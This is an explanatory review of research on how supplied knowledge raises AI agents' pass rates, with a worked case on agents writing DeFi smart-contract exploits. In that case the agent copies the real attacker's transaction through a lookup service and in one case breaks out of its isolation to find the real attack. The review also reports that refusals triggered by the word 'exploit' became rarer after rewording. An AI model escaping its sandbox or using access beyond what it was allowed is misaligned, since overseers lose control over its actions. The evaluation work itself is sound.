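# How much of an AI agent's ability is latent and how much is missing knowledge: measuring gains from supplied domain knowledge

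## Latent ability, missing knowledge and elicitation

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code interpreter. Researchers usually summarise tests of agents with one figure, the share of attempts that succeed. This figure is an imperfect measure of what the model can do, because an agent can fail either because it lacks a skill or because nobody told it a fact on which the task depends. The difference matters for safety as well as for engineering. If a model already has an ability, someone with little data and little computing power may be able to bring it out, whereas teaching the model a new ability takes more of both, in amounts that are easier to predict. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast for fine-tuning (further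 training of a finished model) and adds that a hidden ability may be impossible to distinguish from an absent one by behaviour alone.

### Agents, harnesses and pass rates

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Software called the harness, or scaffold, gives it tools, files and memory and runs it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. An agent also determines independently how to accomplish its task, according to the glossary in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments. An agent's score therefore reflects the model and harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) also points out. Each test measures a configuration,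 meaning one model in one harness with fixed tools, prompts and budget. The budget is usually a cap on tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

A model's outputs vary from run to run, so testers give an agent several attempts at each task and report the pass rate, the share of attempts that meet the task's success test. Even a claim that an agent can do a task should therefore include its pass rate. Anthropic calculates that an agent that passes 75% of single attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

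Supplied knowledge is domain information that someone places within the agent's reach for the task, by hand or through automatic retrieval. The baseline is the same configuration on the same tasks without it. Subtracting the baseline pass rate from the pass rate with the knowledge leaves the gain, in percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of attempts that failed at baseline gives the normalized gain:

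normalized gain = (pass rate with knowledge − baseline pass rate) / (100% − baseline pass rate)

An agent whose success rate rises from 40% to 70% gains 30 points and has a normalized gain of 0.5, because its failure rate has halved. An agent that rises from 90% to 95% has the same normalized gain but gains only 5 points.

### Why evaluators elicit

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025): prompts that encourage the model to plan or break a task up, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, a harness that makes the model refine its work, and several copies of the model criticising one another. AISI's main reason for using them is to avoid underestimating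 what a model can do. A tester who tries one plain prompt and records a failure may clear a model that a skilled user soon gets to succeed. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have brought out hidden abilities in models long after their public release.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt on the same tasks used for the final score may end up with a setup that works only on those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about this, and also says that elicitation should reach the level of ability relevant to the question, which need not be the upper bound of what the model can do. For some questions that level depends on who is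 using the model, because malicious actors differ in technical skill, domain expertise and computing power, as AISI observes.

Supplying knowledge is only partly a form of elicitation. A better prompt draws on what the model already has, while a company's private price rules add information it could not have had. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for different sources of improvement: "inference gain" from more computing at the time of use, "systems gain" from tools and harnesses, and "asset gain" from restricted resources such as classified data or government-held expertise. Most supplied knowledge is more ordinary, such as a handbook or a list of known faults. It is still right to distinguish between using what the model has and adding something new, although a single document often does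 both.

### Three reasons for failure, in one cost calculation

In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test task in which an agent must work out what a product costs from a list of its parts, under invented house rules. Overhead is 12% and compounds at every level of assembly, and a part with no price counts as zero. If $100 worth of parts go into a motor, and the motor goes into a fan with no other priced parts, the fan costs $100 × 1.12 × 1.12, or $125.44. An accountant who adds overhead once gets $112. Both answers are defensible, but $125.44 is the correct one under this company's rules.

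The agent may fail because it lacks information. Without the house rules, it does the arithmetic correctly but follows common practice and answers $112. On the task that Tian and colleagues built, Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code harness, failed all five attempts without the document that held the rules and passed all five with it. When they changed 12% to 15% in the document and altered two other rules, it failed all five again. This is one task with five attempts per condition, but the results suggest that the document's content made the difference, rather than the mere presence of a document.

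An agent may also fail because it doesn't use information it has. It may open the handbook and, twenty steps later, still apply the overhead only once, even though it can state the rule correctly when asked. A similar failure appears on CL-bench, a test that Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote with domain experts, in which each task comes with all the new knowledge it requires. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual grading criteria on CL-bench but passed only 22.55% of the tasks, since missing one criterion fails the whole task. Many of those criteria check local rules, such as a required label or a prescribed order. When the researchers prompted the model to list the rules that a text imposed, its lists covered 94.4% of the rule criteria, so it could find the rules but did not reliably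 follow them while answering.

A model's parameters can also hold information that the model fails to use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. Frontier models encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which models failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts even though they ranked it above every incorrect candidate. Trivia questions are very different from workplace tasks, but these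 results show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

Finally, an agent can have the right rule or a correct plan and still fail to carry it out. If the fan were an aircraft engine with several thousand parts on nine levels, the agent might apply the rule but drop a branch of the parts list and get the total wrong. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes agents that worked on websites from correct plans written by humans but finished only 36.4% of the tasks. They invented actions, followed links to pages that did not exist and repeated themselves. Newer models may well do better.

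The line between unused information and failed execution is blurry. An agent that forgets a rule at step twenty may have failed to use it or been unable to retain it. A practical way to decide is to give the agent a reminder that adds no new information. If "follow the handbook" is enough to get the right total, the agent had the information but wasn't using it. If it still fails with the rule restated at every step, it can't do the work in that configuration.

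### Three kinds of supplied knowledge

Some facts cannot be derived, such as private conventions and events after the model's training ended. An agent cannot work out the 12% from an instruction that mentions only "the established in-house specification", so failure without the handbook is almost no evidence about its ability. Some private rules are easy to guess, however. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested assistants whose users had standing rules that the task did not state. Agents that were given the rules succeeded in 67.5–100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of work. Agents that were not given them succeeded in 1.9–15.1% of cases on shopping tasks, but 30.3–63.6% on office tasks, where cues in the task or ordinary habits were often enough.

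An agent could derive other facts with effort. Tian and colleagues give the example of a particular formula for estimating the volatility of a share price. A capable agent can reconstruct such a formula, though it may get details wrong or run out of time. In the fan example, a method for catching a part that wrongly lists itself among its own components would also be this kind of knowledge. Supplying it saves work and removes a chance of error, and the benefit should shrink as the agent's budget grows. An agent given only the raw material for a derivation still has to work out the result. The models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of tasks on average, but only 11.8% of those that required finding patterns in data or working inside a simulated environment.

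Supplied knowledge can also be procedural, covering what to do in what order, what to check, and when to stop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "procedural gap" between having tools and using them well. A search tool, for example, doesn't come with advice on when to search. Developers fill this gap with skills, which are reusable packages of written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load while working. A skill for the cost task might tell the agent to start at the deepest level, add overhead while moving up, and check one branch by hand. None of this is secret, so if the skill raises the pass rate, perhaps the model already knew the steps but hadn't organised them. But the person who wrote the skill may also have done the hard part. A script that computed the whole total would leave the agent almost nothing to demonstrate.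 Tian and colleagues keep complete solution scripts out of their documents, so the agent still has to organise the work.

Real handbooks mix all of this on the same page, which is one reason their effect is hard to interpret.

### Latent relative to what

A latent ability is one that a model has but does not show under a test's ordinary conditions. The model's pass rate, *p*(*c*, *b*, *I*), depends on its configuration *c*, its budget *b* and the information *I* within its reach. The ability is latent at a given point (*c*, *b*, *I*) if *p* is low there but rises under another configuration or a larger budget while *I* stays the same. Knowledge *K* was missing if *p* stays low under every reasonable configuration and budget with *I* alone, but rises once *K* is added to *I*. A tester can show that an ability was latent by finding one setup that works, but to show that the ability was absent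 or that the information was missing, they would have to rule out every untried setup.

Configuration alone can change a score greatly. *DUDA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents diagnose urban problems from mixed data, also measures the effect of removing parts of the harness. One agent's score fell from 28.5% to 13.7% without code execution, and to zero without the specialised tools. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a set of security questions because the test capped answers at five tokens, below the service's minimum, and the grader marked the resulting error messages as answers. With a cap of sixteen tokens, the score was 81.4%.

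Tian and colleagues found a subtler instance with the cost task. Qwen3.6-Plus failed all five attempts in an agent harness, even though the rules document was available. When they pasted the same document and the data into plain conversations, the model recited the rules correctly and got the right answer in all ten. Its failures in the harness were therefore not due to missing knowledge or an inability to apply the rules. Tian and colleagues suspect that it had trouble finding files, using tools or formatting its output.

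An agent's measured ability also depends on its token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more per task. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that one recent model completes 80% of the time rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, measured by how long a human would take. A model may fail at the smaller budget only because the run stopped early, which is why McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, want evaluators to report capability as a function of computing used. Evaluators should treat the available information the same way, because a claim such as "the model can cost a product" is incomplete without stating what the model was given to read.

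### What a rise in the pass rate leaves open

Suppose the cost agent's pass rate rises from 20% to 70% when it gets the handbook. The agent may have lacked the house rules, or it may have known a similar rule from training and needed a reminder. Or the handbook may have laid out the work so clearly that a job that used to overrun the budget now fits within it. The pass rate and the gain would be the same in all three cases.

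Supplied knowledge may improve a model's score merely by reminding it of information it already has. Zhong and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's pass rate on CL-bench from 22.55% to 28.14% without adding any information about the task. The model wrote its own list of rules from the text it already had, answered with the list in view, and then checked and repaired its answer. General self-criticism with the same amount of computing brought no such gain, and lists from other tasks pushed the score below the baseline. Someone who saw only that the score rose when the list was added might have concluded that the model had lacked information.

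Sorting failures by hand beforehand partly predicts which ones supplied knowledge will fix. *SkillSmith* (2026) sorts 36 failures of a small, locally run agent into 33 that came from missing rules or procedures and 3 that came from a lack of capability. Supplying the knowledge fixed 26 of the 33 and one of the three capability failures. Systems with similar overall scores can also fail for different reasons, as they did in *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants. Anthropic's Fable more often lacked information it needed, while Alibaba's Qwen more often restricted itself in ways that nothing in the task supported. In one case Qwen decided that a second record must be missing, planned to retry when it arrived, and never did. More background facts would help an assistant like Fable much more than one like Qwen.

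When the score of an agent that attacks smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) rises from 10% to 70% after it receives background notes, the notes may have supplied new knowledge, reminded the agent of something it already knew, or included part of the solution. Telling these apart requires separate evidence about what the model knew before it read the notes.

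## A worked case: smart contract attacks with and without background notes

The rise from 10% to 70% comes from an experiment at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Daejun Park and Matt Gleason asked in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* (April 2026) whether someone without expertise could point an ordinary coding agent at a flawed financial program and get a working attack. DeFi, or decentralised finance, is lending and trading that runs on programs instead of banks. The experiment is small, but it runs into most of the problems of measuring gains from supplied knowledge.

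### Contracts, prices and twenty past attacks

Each smart contract sits at a fixed address on its blockchain, a shared public ledger, and anyone can call its functions by sending it a transaction. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that such programs run exchanges and lending markets that together hold billions of dollars, and that a successful attack usually takes the money immediately and irreversibly. They add that these programs are convenient for testing because the same starting state and the same transactions always produce the same result. A tester can therefore copy the ledger as it stood on a certain day and let an agent attack the copy.

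*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines price manipulation as an attack on a contract that values something by a current price, which the attacker can distort briefly within a single transaction. A pawnbroker who valued gold by the latest sale at one small market stall would have the same weakness. Someone could briefly push up the price at that stall, pawn a cheap ring for far more than it is worth, and never come back for it. Park and Gleason chose this kind of attack because it is easy to see that the pricing method is unsound, but much harder to devise a scheme that makes money after costs.

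The 20 cases came from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past attacks that volunteers have rebuilt as runnable tests. They were the Ethereum incidents that the collection lists as price manipulation, minus a few that didn't belong in that category. The agent was GPT-5.4, on its "Extra High" reasoning setting, in OpenAI's Codex harness, with standard tools for writing and testing contracts. For each case it received the address of the target contract, the relevant point in the ledger's history, a copy of the ledger, and a service for looking up source code. It had to find the price manipulation flaw and write a proof of concept, a test program showing that someone could trigger the flaw. An attempt succeeded if the program made a simulated profit of more than $100.

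Even without notes, the agent knew that the contract had a flaw and what kind of flaw it was, which someone auditing an unfamiliar contract would not know. It did not know how the flaw worked, how to exploit it, or which other contracts the attack involved. The experiment therefore measures how much notes help an agent that is already looking for the right kind of flaw.

### Ten successes, then two, then fourteen

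On the first run the agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. Park and Gleason then found that it had used the real attacker's transaction as a model for its own program. The agent had access to this transaction because the service for looking up source code also listed transactions, including later ones. Park and Gleason restricted the service to source code, fixed the copied ledger at one moment and blocked all other network access. The agent then succeeded in 2 of the 20 cases, which became the baseline. The success rate on the first run was five times what GPT-5.4 achieved in isolation.

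To produce the notes, Park and Gleason then had an AI analyse each of the 20 incidents and record its root cause, the path of the attack and the mechanisms that made it work. From these analyses they built a classification of patterns. They also wrote a workflow, which ran from obtaining the code to testing the finished program, and templates for several attack scenarios. The agent received all of this as skills. Park and Gleason kept the patterns general to avoid fitting individual cases too closely, but the skills covered every type of flaw in the test. With the skills, the agent succeeded in 14 of the 20 cases.

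| Condition | Successes | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the real attacks within reach | 10 of 20 | 50% | 29.9–70.1% |
| Isolated, without notes (baseline) | 2 of 20 | 10% | 2.8–30.1% |
| Isolated, with notes | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48.1–85.5% |

The gain is 60 percentage points. The normalized gain is (70 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 67%, so the notes removed two thirds of the failures.

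The last column of the table shows how little 20 cases can settle. A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying pass rates that fit reasonably well with an observed count. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would put the baseline between −3% and 23%, though a pass rate can't be negative. The Wilson intervals for the runs with and without notes do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise. A more sensitive test would compare the two conditions incident by incident, but Park and Gleason published only totals. The size of the gain is much less certain than its existence, since the nearest ends of the two intervals are only 18 points apart.

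Another limitation is that the 20 incidents are not a random sample from a larger population, as these intervals assume. They make up nearly all the Ethereum price manipulation cases in one collection, and Park and Gleason wrote the notes from those same cases. At best, 48.1–85.5% describes the agent's success rate on further contracts that its notes covered equally well.

### How the agent failed with the notes in hand

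The agent still failed in six cases. Park and Gleason report that it identified the central flaw in each but didn't turn it into a profitable attack. They describe three of these failures in some detail.

In one case the agent reconstructed most of the attack. It then compared the cost with the profit available from each of several markets separately and concluded that the attack would lose money. The real attacker had combined steps to extract more than any single market offered, an idea the agent did not reach in any run.

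In another case, the agent found almost nothing worth taking where it expected the profit to be, so it declared the attack impossible. The profit was in an asset it had considered only as a means to the attack. In some runs the agent also tried one way of shifting the price, saw that the price barely moved, and inferred that the contract's price source was safe, though it had shown only that one method didn't work.

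The remaining example is the strangest, because the attack was fairly simple and the agent had the right strategy every time but, as Park and Gleason put it, "rejected its own correct answer". The contract had a guard that blocked any trade beyond a certain limit. The agent found the guard and explored how much room it left, but wrongly estimated that the profit within the limit was too small and gave up.

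These are failures of reasoning, not of coding or tool use. The agent either had most of the pieces of an attack and didn't combine them, or had a sound plan and dropped it because of a wrong number. Park and Gleason suggest that mathematical optimisation tools could help the agent get the numbers right, and that harnesses built for planning and backtracking could help it combine the pieces. If they're right, some of these failures are due to the configuration rather than the model. They leave open whether the limits are fundamental or could be overcome with better prompts and harnesses.

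The first of these cases is also hard to classify. The missing step depended on leverage (borrowing to enlarge a position), and the notes included a template for leverage. Perhaps the agent had the relevant information and did not use it, or the template was too general to lead it to this step. Reminding the agent to reconsider the template, without adding new facts, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

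### Giving up early and refusing to start

The success threshold affected the agent's behaviour. Park and Gleason originally set it at $10,000. The agent would make a rough estimate, decide that $10,000 was out of reach and abandon the search, even in incidents where the real losses exceeded $1 million. When the threshold was $100, the agent stuck with its strategies for longer and solved more cases. The change gave it no new information about the contracts or the attacks, so some of its ability seems to have been latent.

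It is unclear how much of this ability was latent. Park and Gleason give no counts for the two thresholds, and lowering the threshold both encourages the agent to continue and makes smaller profits count as successes. A program that earns $500 fails at $10,000 and passes at $100, even if the agent worked the same way both times. A fairer comparison would give the agent a $10,000 target in one condition and a $100 target in the other, but count only profits above $10,000 in both. Any remaining improvement would come from persistence.

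Refusals also distort the pass rate. In early runs the agent sometimes declined the task and ended the session, apparently because the notes contained the word "exploit". Different wording and an explanation of the purpose made this much rarer. An attempt that ends in a refusal makes no money and so fails the $100 test, but this isn't evidence that the agent lacks skill. Badly worded notes could therefore lower a pass rate even if every fact in them were right. Park and Gleason do not report how many attempts ended in refusal or whether any of them remain in the final counts.

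In another case, the agent broke out of its isolation, looked up the real attack and used it to write a successful program. It is unclear whether the published totals include that success.

### Is execution the bottleneck?

Park and Gleason designed the notes to test this question. They reasoned that if the agent fell short of 100% even with the answers built into its guidance, "the bottleneck isn't knowledge but execution". The agent did fall short, and they drew that conclusion.

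Their results only partly support this claim. With notes, the agent succeeded in 14 cases, at least 12 of which it had failed at baseline. For most of the incidents, then, the notes supplied something the agent needed but lacked or had not used. Execution can be the bottleneck in at most the six cases that the agent still failed with notes.

Even for those six, the argument works only if the notes held all the relevant knowledge, and they didn't. Park and Gleason deliberately kept the patterns general, and they found that more case-specific skills improved the success rate further, so missing information was still holding the agent back. But an agent given the finished program in its notes would only have to copy it. Somewhere between a general pattern and a finished program, whoever writes the notes starts doing the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. The 70% score therefore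 depends on how specific Park and Gleason made the notes as well as on what the agent could do.

It is also unclear which part of the notes helped. The agent received the root causes, patterns, workflow and templates together, and there was no placebo, such as notes of similar length with an orderly workflow but no facts about price manipulation. Some of the gain may have come from the agent working more methodically or taking longer to give up. The effect of changing the dollar threshold makes this a serious possibility.

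Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPoC*, did separate the parts. Their system writes attacks with the help of a knowledge base in three layers, which describe how financial contracts work, how they go wrong, and what building blocks attacks consist of. They drew this knowledge from audit reports and analyses of real attacks, but left out the 88 incidents on which they tested the system. The number of incidents in which the system, running on GPT-5, found the flaw and then exploited it depended heavily on the layers:

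| Knowledge available | Flaws found (of 88) | Flaws exploited (of 88) |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 82 | 69 |
| Without the attack building blocks | 80 | 1 |
| Attack building blocks only | 17 | 11 |
| None | 16 | 0 |

Without the building blocks, the system found nearly as many flaws as it did with them but could exploit almost none. This resembles the failures that Park and Gleason describe, except that here supplying more knowledge removed the obstacle. A document can supply much of the knowledge needed to carry out an attack.

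The size of the drop is probably misleading, though. The system leads the model through the layers in order, so removing one may disrupt the procedure as well as withhold facts. With no layers, it exploited nothing. Yet in a separate comparison by Liang and colleagues, a rival system that relies mainly on the model's own ability exploited 15 of 31 incidents from the same set, using o3, an older model than GPT-5. The zero is therefore due more to removing a part the system depends on than to the limits of GPT-5.

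Liang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that is closer to Park and Gleason's. They ran GPT-5 ten times on one price manipulation case, five times with a step-by-step prompt and five times with relevant entries from the knowledge base. With the prompt alone, it recognised the flaw in all five runs and explained the root cause in three, but never produced an attack strategy or a working program. With the knowledge entries, it produced a strategy in all five runs and a working program in four. Liang and colleagues chose this one case to illustrate their method, so it proves little about how often knowledge helps. It does show that an agent can look as if it "knows the flaw but can't execute" when it would succeed with more information.

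Execution can still be hard. Agents in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* detected up to 65% of the flaws in recent incidents but exploited none in 110 attempts, although the original EVMbench study had found discovery harder than exploitation.

### Notes drawn from the test cases

Park and Gleason acknowledge that they would need more experiments to learn whether their skills work on other contracts. They could have tested this with the same 20 incidents by writing the notes for each case from the other 19. Instead, the notes the agent used on each case were based partly on that case.

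Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Copying*, give some idea of how much this could matter. They rebuilt past incidents as local test contracts, then altered the contracts to keep the flaw but block the original attack. Two models, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, tried to exploit 61 incidents with and without a published answer to the original case. On the unaltered contracts, the answer raised the average success rate by 33.6 points, from 51.6% to 85.2%. On contracts with two such alterations combined, the answer raised the rate by only 9.8 points, from 62.3% to 72.1%. The normalized gain fell from 69%, close to the figure for Park and Gleason's notes, to 26%.

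Nearly half of that fall came from the higher success rate without the answer, so not all of it means that the answer had become less useful. The differences in success between the original and altered contracts are also small enough to be chance. Park and Gleason's notes might transfer better, because a classification of patterns is less specific than a published answer. The same experiment gives slight support for this. When the models only had to locate and explain the flaw, the benefit of having the answer fell less steeply, from 38.5 to 27.0 points, because the explanation often remained correct after the attack had stopped working. Still, the same notes would probably add less than 60 points on a contract that had not been used to write them.

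### Newer models

The experiment covered one model in one harness, and that model is no longer recent. Park and Gleason wrote that they planned to try Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced after their tests, once they had access. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 20 cases on a newer model.

The closest substitute comes from Huang and colleagues, who also drew on DeFiHackLabs. They ran Codex with several OpenAI models on 200 incidents of all types, and told the agent both the type of flaw and the function that contained it. They scored each case by the agent's profit as a share of the real attacker's, capped at 100%. The average score was 17.5% for GPT-5.2, 43.3% for GPT-5.4 and 43.7% for its successor, GPT-5.5. The difference between the last two was slightly larger on the hardest cases, 30.7% against 33.2%. GPT-5.5's total profit was more than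 double GPT-5.4's, at $57.4 million against $25.3 million, but a few very large incidents can dominate such a total. Gains evidently vary widely from one version to the next, so extending a trend would be an unwise way to guess how a newer model would do on Park and Gleason's cases.

It would also be unwise to attribute the gap between the 43.3% and GPT-5.4's baseline of 10% to the extra hints, because Huang and colleagues included simpler types of flaw, gave partial credit, and let the agent check its profit with a dedicated tool. They also warn that the models' training data may have included accounts of these incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on exploiting incidents from before 2025 and 38.8% on later ones. The same concern applies to Park and Gleason's 20 incidents, which are all public. Their isolated agent solved only two, so whatever GPT-5.4 remembered was not enough by itself,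 but the notes may have worked partly by helping it recall cases from its training data.

Other tests suggest that newer models are better at carrying out long attacks, which is where GPT-5.4 struggled. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports AISI results in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. No model before Mythos had completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, calls Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits. The 10% baseline is therefore probably out of date, but a rerun is still needed because breaking into a company's network takes different skills from finding a profitable sequence of trades. The baseline matters because it limits the possible gain from notes. A model that solved 60%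 of the cases without them could gain at most 40 percentage points.

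## How much supplied knowledge helps in different kinds of work

A gain of 60 percentage points, like the one from the notes on smart contracts, is unusually large. On a set of 87 professional tasks, from flood-risk analysis to repairing software that no longer builds, supplied knowledge raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points. Agents went from almost always failing one of these tasks to almost always passing it, but did slightly worse on a few others. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this variation but have tested only some of them.

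### 87 tasks with and without skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks, selected from 400 that 142 contributors submitted. Each task comes with data, a human-written instruction, a folder of skills and a program that checks the result. A specialist without AI would need an estimated one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four hours for another 28.

An agent attempts each task under two conditions that are identical except that one includes a folder of skills. The instruction never names a skill, so the agent has to find the relevant one itself. A skill may explain how to handle a class of problems but must not contain the answer to the specific task. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of 15 models and four harnesses, running each task three times per condition, for a total of 9,396 runs.

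The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. The average normalized gain was 25.5%, so the skills removed about a quarter of the failures. Every configuration improved, from 4.1 points for Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Skills can also make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time with skills, slightly more often than GLM 5.1 did without them.

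These figures describe good skills on tasks where skills help. Reviewers rejected tasks on which agents did about equally well with and without skills, and contributors had to confirm that skills made their task much easier. The skills came from the top quarter of those available, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, against 6.2 for public skills in general. An ordinary skill on an ordinary task would probably help by less than 16.6 points. Li and colleagues also had no control document of similar length, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from having more text.

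### Differences between fields

The gain was three times as large in natural science as in mathematics. The last column of this table shows the normalized gain calculated from each field's pass rates.

| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
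| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Room for improvement doesn't explain this pattern. Agents gained the most in natural science, even though they already passed 42% of attempts there without skills, one of the highest baselines. Finance had the lowest baseline and a below-average gain. Li and colleagues suggest that models saw much more programming and mathematics in training than specialised procedures such as scientific signal processing. This is plausible, but they did not measure what was in the training data.

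The ranking is also fragile because one task can greatly change a field's gain. On a software engineering task about a language model's cache, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. Without that task, software engineering's gain would fall from 11.6 points to about 6. On a task about detecting network intrusions, the pass rate rose from 0% to 81.5%. If that task counts as cybersecurity, it accounts for more than half of that field's gain.

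The tasks with the largest gains show more clearly what the skills contributed. In one, agents had to use streamflow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The skill names the distribution that American government hydrologists use, Log-Pearson Type III, and shows how to call the relevant functions. With it, 68.5% passed. Log-Pearson Type III is standard in hydrology, so it was probably in the models' training data, and the skill may have helped them choose among methods they already knew. In another task, analysing hedge funds' regulatory filings, agents never succeeded without a skill but succeeded 68.5% of the time with one that explained where to find the filings and how to compare them between quarters. Skills for the ten most improved tasks often included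 scripts with well-chosen settings, or the exact file format that the checking program expected, so some of the gain came from work already done in writing the skills.

The benefit varies between tasks even within one profession. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents on 12 kinds of investment work, scored from 0 to 1. Skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, excluding one model that never scored. On building an unconstrained optimal portfolio, the score rose from 0.247 to 0.719. On extracting standard figures from company accounts, it stayed at 0.68, since agents could already do this with a general query tool. The gains may not come from knowledge alone, because agents without the skills also lacked the accompanying calculation tools, and the biggest gains came on tasks that needed heavy calculation.

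The average pass rate was lower with skills on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 of the 54 runs in each condition, and drops of that size could easily be chance. An average over 18 configurations can also hide a skill that helps some agents and harms others.

### The same skills in different configurations

SkillsBench tested three models in two harnesses each, and all three gained more in their own developer's harness. Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same baseline in both, 43.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 42.1% in the open-source OpenHands, but gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Google's harness and 19.0 in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 gained 19.7 points in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8 in OpenHands. Bek and colleagues also found that gains differed between harnesses when they repeated their finance tests in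 a second one. The gain rose from 0.28 to 0.44 in portfolio construction and from 0.22 to 0.46 in risk management.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the configuration more systematically in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. They ran three models in each of three harnesses on the same 87 tasks, again with three runs per condition. Each cell below shows the pass rate without skills, the pass rate with skills, and the gain in points.

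| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1% → 54.0% (+11.9) | 30.7% → 47.9% (+17.2) | 24.1% → 43.7% (+19.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% (+10.3) | 35.6% → 50.2% (+14.6) | 36.4% → 48.3% (+11.9) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% (+4.6) | 3.4% → 17.2% (+13.8) | 13.4% → 24.5% (+11.1) |

GPT-5.5 gained most in OpenCode, the harness where its baseline was lowest, so the skills may have made up for something OpenCode lacked. Qwen's baseline was lowest in Codex, but it gained least there, perhaps because it struggled to work in that harness. A low baseline can therefore mean either that an agent has a lot to gain from supplied knowledge or that it can't use it.

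GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 19.7 points in one study and 11.9 in the other, on nominally the same tasks. Cheng and colleagues even told their agents to consult the skills, which Li and colleagues did not. Chance, reasoning settings or software versions may explain part of the difference. Knowing the model and the harness is evidently not enough to reproduce a gain.

Cheng and colleagues found that on 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%), the same skills raised the pass rate in some configurations and lowered it in others. That count probably overstates the problem, because each condition had only three runs. If a task had a 50% pass rate in all nine configurations and the skills made no difference, chance alone would produce at least one apparent gain and one apparent loss about 95% of the time. Chance has less effect on the many tasks that are much easier or harder than that, but it could still account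 for a good share of the 32.

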